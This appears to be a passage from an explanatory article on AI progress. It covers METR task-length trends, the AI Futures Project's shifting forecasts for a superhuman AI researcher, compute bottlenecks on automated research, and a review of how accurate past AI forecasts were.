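|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
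| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The length doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The gains from reasoning training therefore came well before the two years were up. The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen faster since the first reasoning models, which is consistent with this.

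Practical use took longer. According to Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said it would take a decade to make them work. By December, about 15 months after the first reasoning model, new coding agents had completely changed his mind, and tens of thousands of other programmers said they could leave Claude Opus 4.5 to do substantial projects alone.

Mathematics fits the two-year rule better. AI systems won gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but all failed the hardest problem. Several systems got a perfect score in July 2026, 22 months after the first reasoning model, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

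The proposal was roughly right about when the technique would mature, but it overestimated how long coding gains would take and greatly overestimated how long it would take to copy the first results, which DeepSeek did in about four months. "Used well" is also vague enough that almost any success in 2026 or 2027 would count. A range of one to two years, with some benefits arriving almost immediately, fits the record better.

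METR's test can't establish how far the technique had come by September 2026. Its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit in February. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, and the human experts whose times it uses were new to the projects, so someone who knew the code could have worked faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that models' ability to help with AI research is still rising quickly but becoming harder to measure.

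### Will automated research make past durations obsolete?

Nearly all of these durations come from a period when people did most of the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this period is almost over. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if labs do not deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

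The group's straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing ideas and experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to cases that match METR's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That estimate was the largest single reason for the new forecasts, so if it is too high, most of these dates are probably too early.

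The group has revised its forecasts several times. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a revision towards later dates in December 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) barely changed them in August.

| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
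|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding |
| December 2025 | Automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to its model |
| April 2026 | Automated coding by mid-2028, in Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast |
| August 2026 | An even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, according to Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, more likely than not |

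The rows describe different milestones, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the expected date for automation moved back by about three years and then forward again within a year. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but revisions this large suggest the next one could be large too.

Others accept that progress has sped up but are less sure about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target for an AI researcher is March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

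One argument for slower change is that research needs chips as well as researchers. Wiblin argued in July 2026 that if Anthropic automated all its staff, access to compute would limit its progress even more than it does now. Anthropic's research team had already grown from tens of people to thousands without a radical speed-up. Research problems also get harder over time. An AI researcher told Wiblin that a year of PhD work from a decade ago would now take an afternoon, yet better tools had only kept the field's progress roughly steady.

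*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at a leading lab 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Overall progress sped up less because engineering is only part of the researchers' work, and better methods depend on experiments as well as people. Better methods also account for only perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress, and the rest comes from more training compute and data.

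In the hypothetical 12-month project, the final run and the experiments take seven months, so agents that did everything else instantly would make the project only 1.7 times as fast. Agents could not achieve even that speedup, because some of the other five months is spent waiting for outside testers.

Better research taste could partly overcome this limit, because a lab that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how good AI's research taste is now. In the median case of the AI Futures Project's adjusted model, AI already matched a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the tests in which agents failed to match a recent training method and abandoned sensible ideas too early, although Anthropic's unreleased models may be better. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet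 make the most important contributions to training on its own (reported by ETV Bharat).

The evidence since July has mostly favoured the side expecting faster change. Wiblin had pointed out that Claude Mythos Preview brought six months of progress in three, but that progress over the next two months returned to the old pace. That suggested a one-off jump from a larger model. Anthropic's later unreleased models do not fit this explanation. Zvi notes that when they are included, the company's scores have kept rising faster than before. METR's estimate for AI's contribution is also well above the 1.15 to 1.3 times that researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected for 2026. But the speed-up surprised the AI Futures Project too, since in August even its most aggressive model implied less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

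METR found no bottleneck in methods, compute or data that was likely to stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger than it is.

Project times from 2023 or 2024 are already a doubtful guide to how long the human part of the work will take in 2027. Construction times should change less, because most of the large data centres that will open in 2027 are already being built. A pretraining run will still take weeks or months. Even so, a lab might reach a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 without waiting for these slower stages, through post-training and better methods on chips it already has.

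### How earlier forecasts have done

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Most had been too slow, including many of Todd's own.

| Measure | Forecast | Forecaster | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
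| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

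Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a pace between the old one and the new. Second, Todd had misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. When models improve steadily, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent represents about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

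FrontierMath shows how much this matters. A forecaster can extrapolate the odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved) instead of the score. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the score was 2 per cent when forecasters began predicting 2025 and 40.7 per cent at the end of that year, so the odds rose about 34-fold, from 0.02 to 0.69. Nine more months at the same rate would multiply the odds by 14, to about 9.6, which corresponds to a score of 91 per cent. The actual score in September was 94 per cent.

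That extrapolation looks impressive but depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's o3 had already raised the score to 24 per cent around the start of 2025, and extrapolating from that score gives a forecast of only 55 per cent for September 2026. Both versions come closer than Todd's 32 per cent, which models passed before 2026 began.

Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. In Epoch AI's review, the median forecast was a FrontierMath score of 40 per cent by the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Forecasters were also close on a test of AI research tasks, but they underestimated the score on a hacking test by 20 percentage points. Predicting one year ahead is easier than predicting several, and forecasters could see o3's result early on.

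*AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, forecast faster progress than occurred on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75 per cent. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a yearly rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

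Progress was also uneven across tasks. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence made ten predictions for the year, and by August it judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while organising events and making videos were roughly on schedule. AI agents were still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Todd and most other forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.
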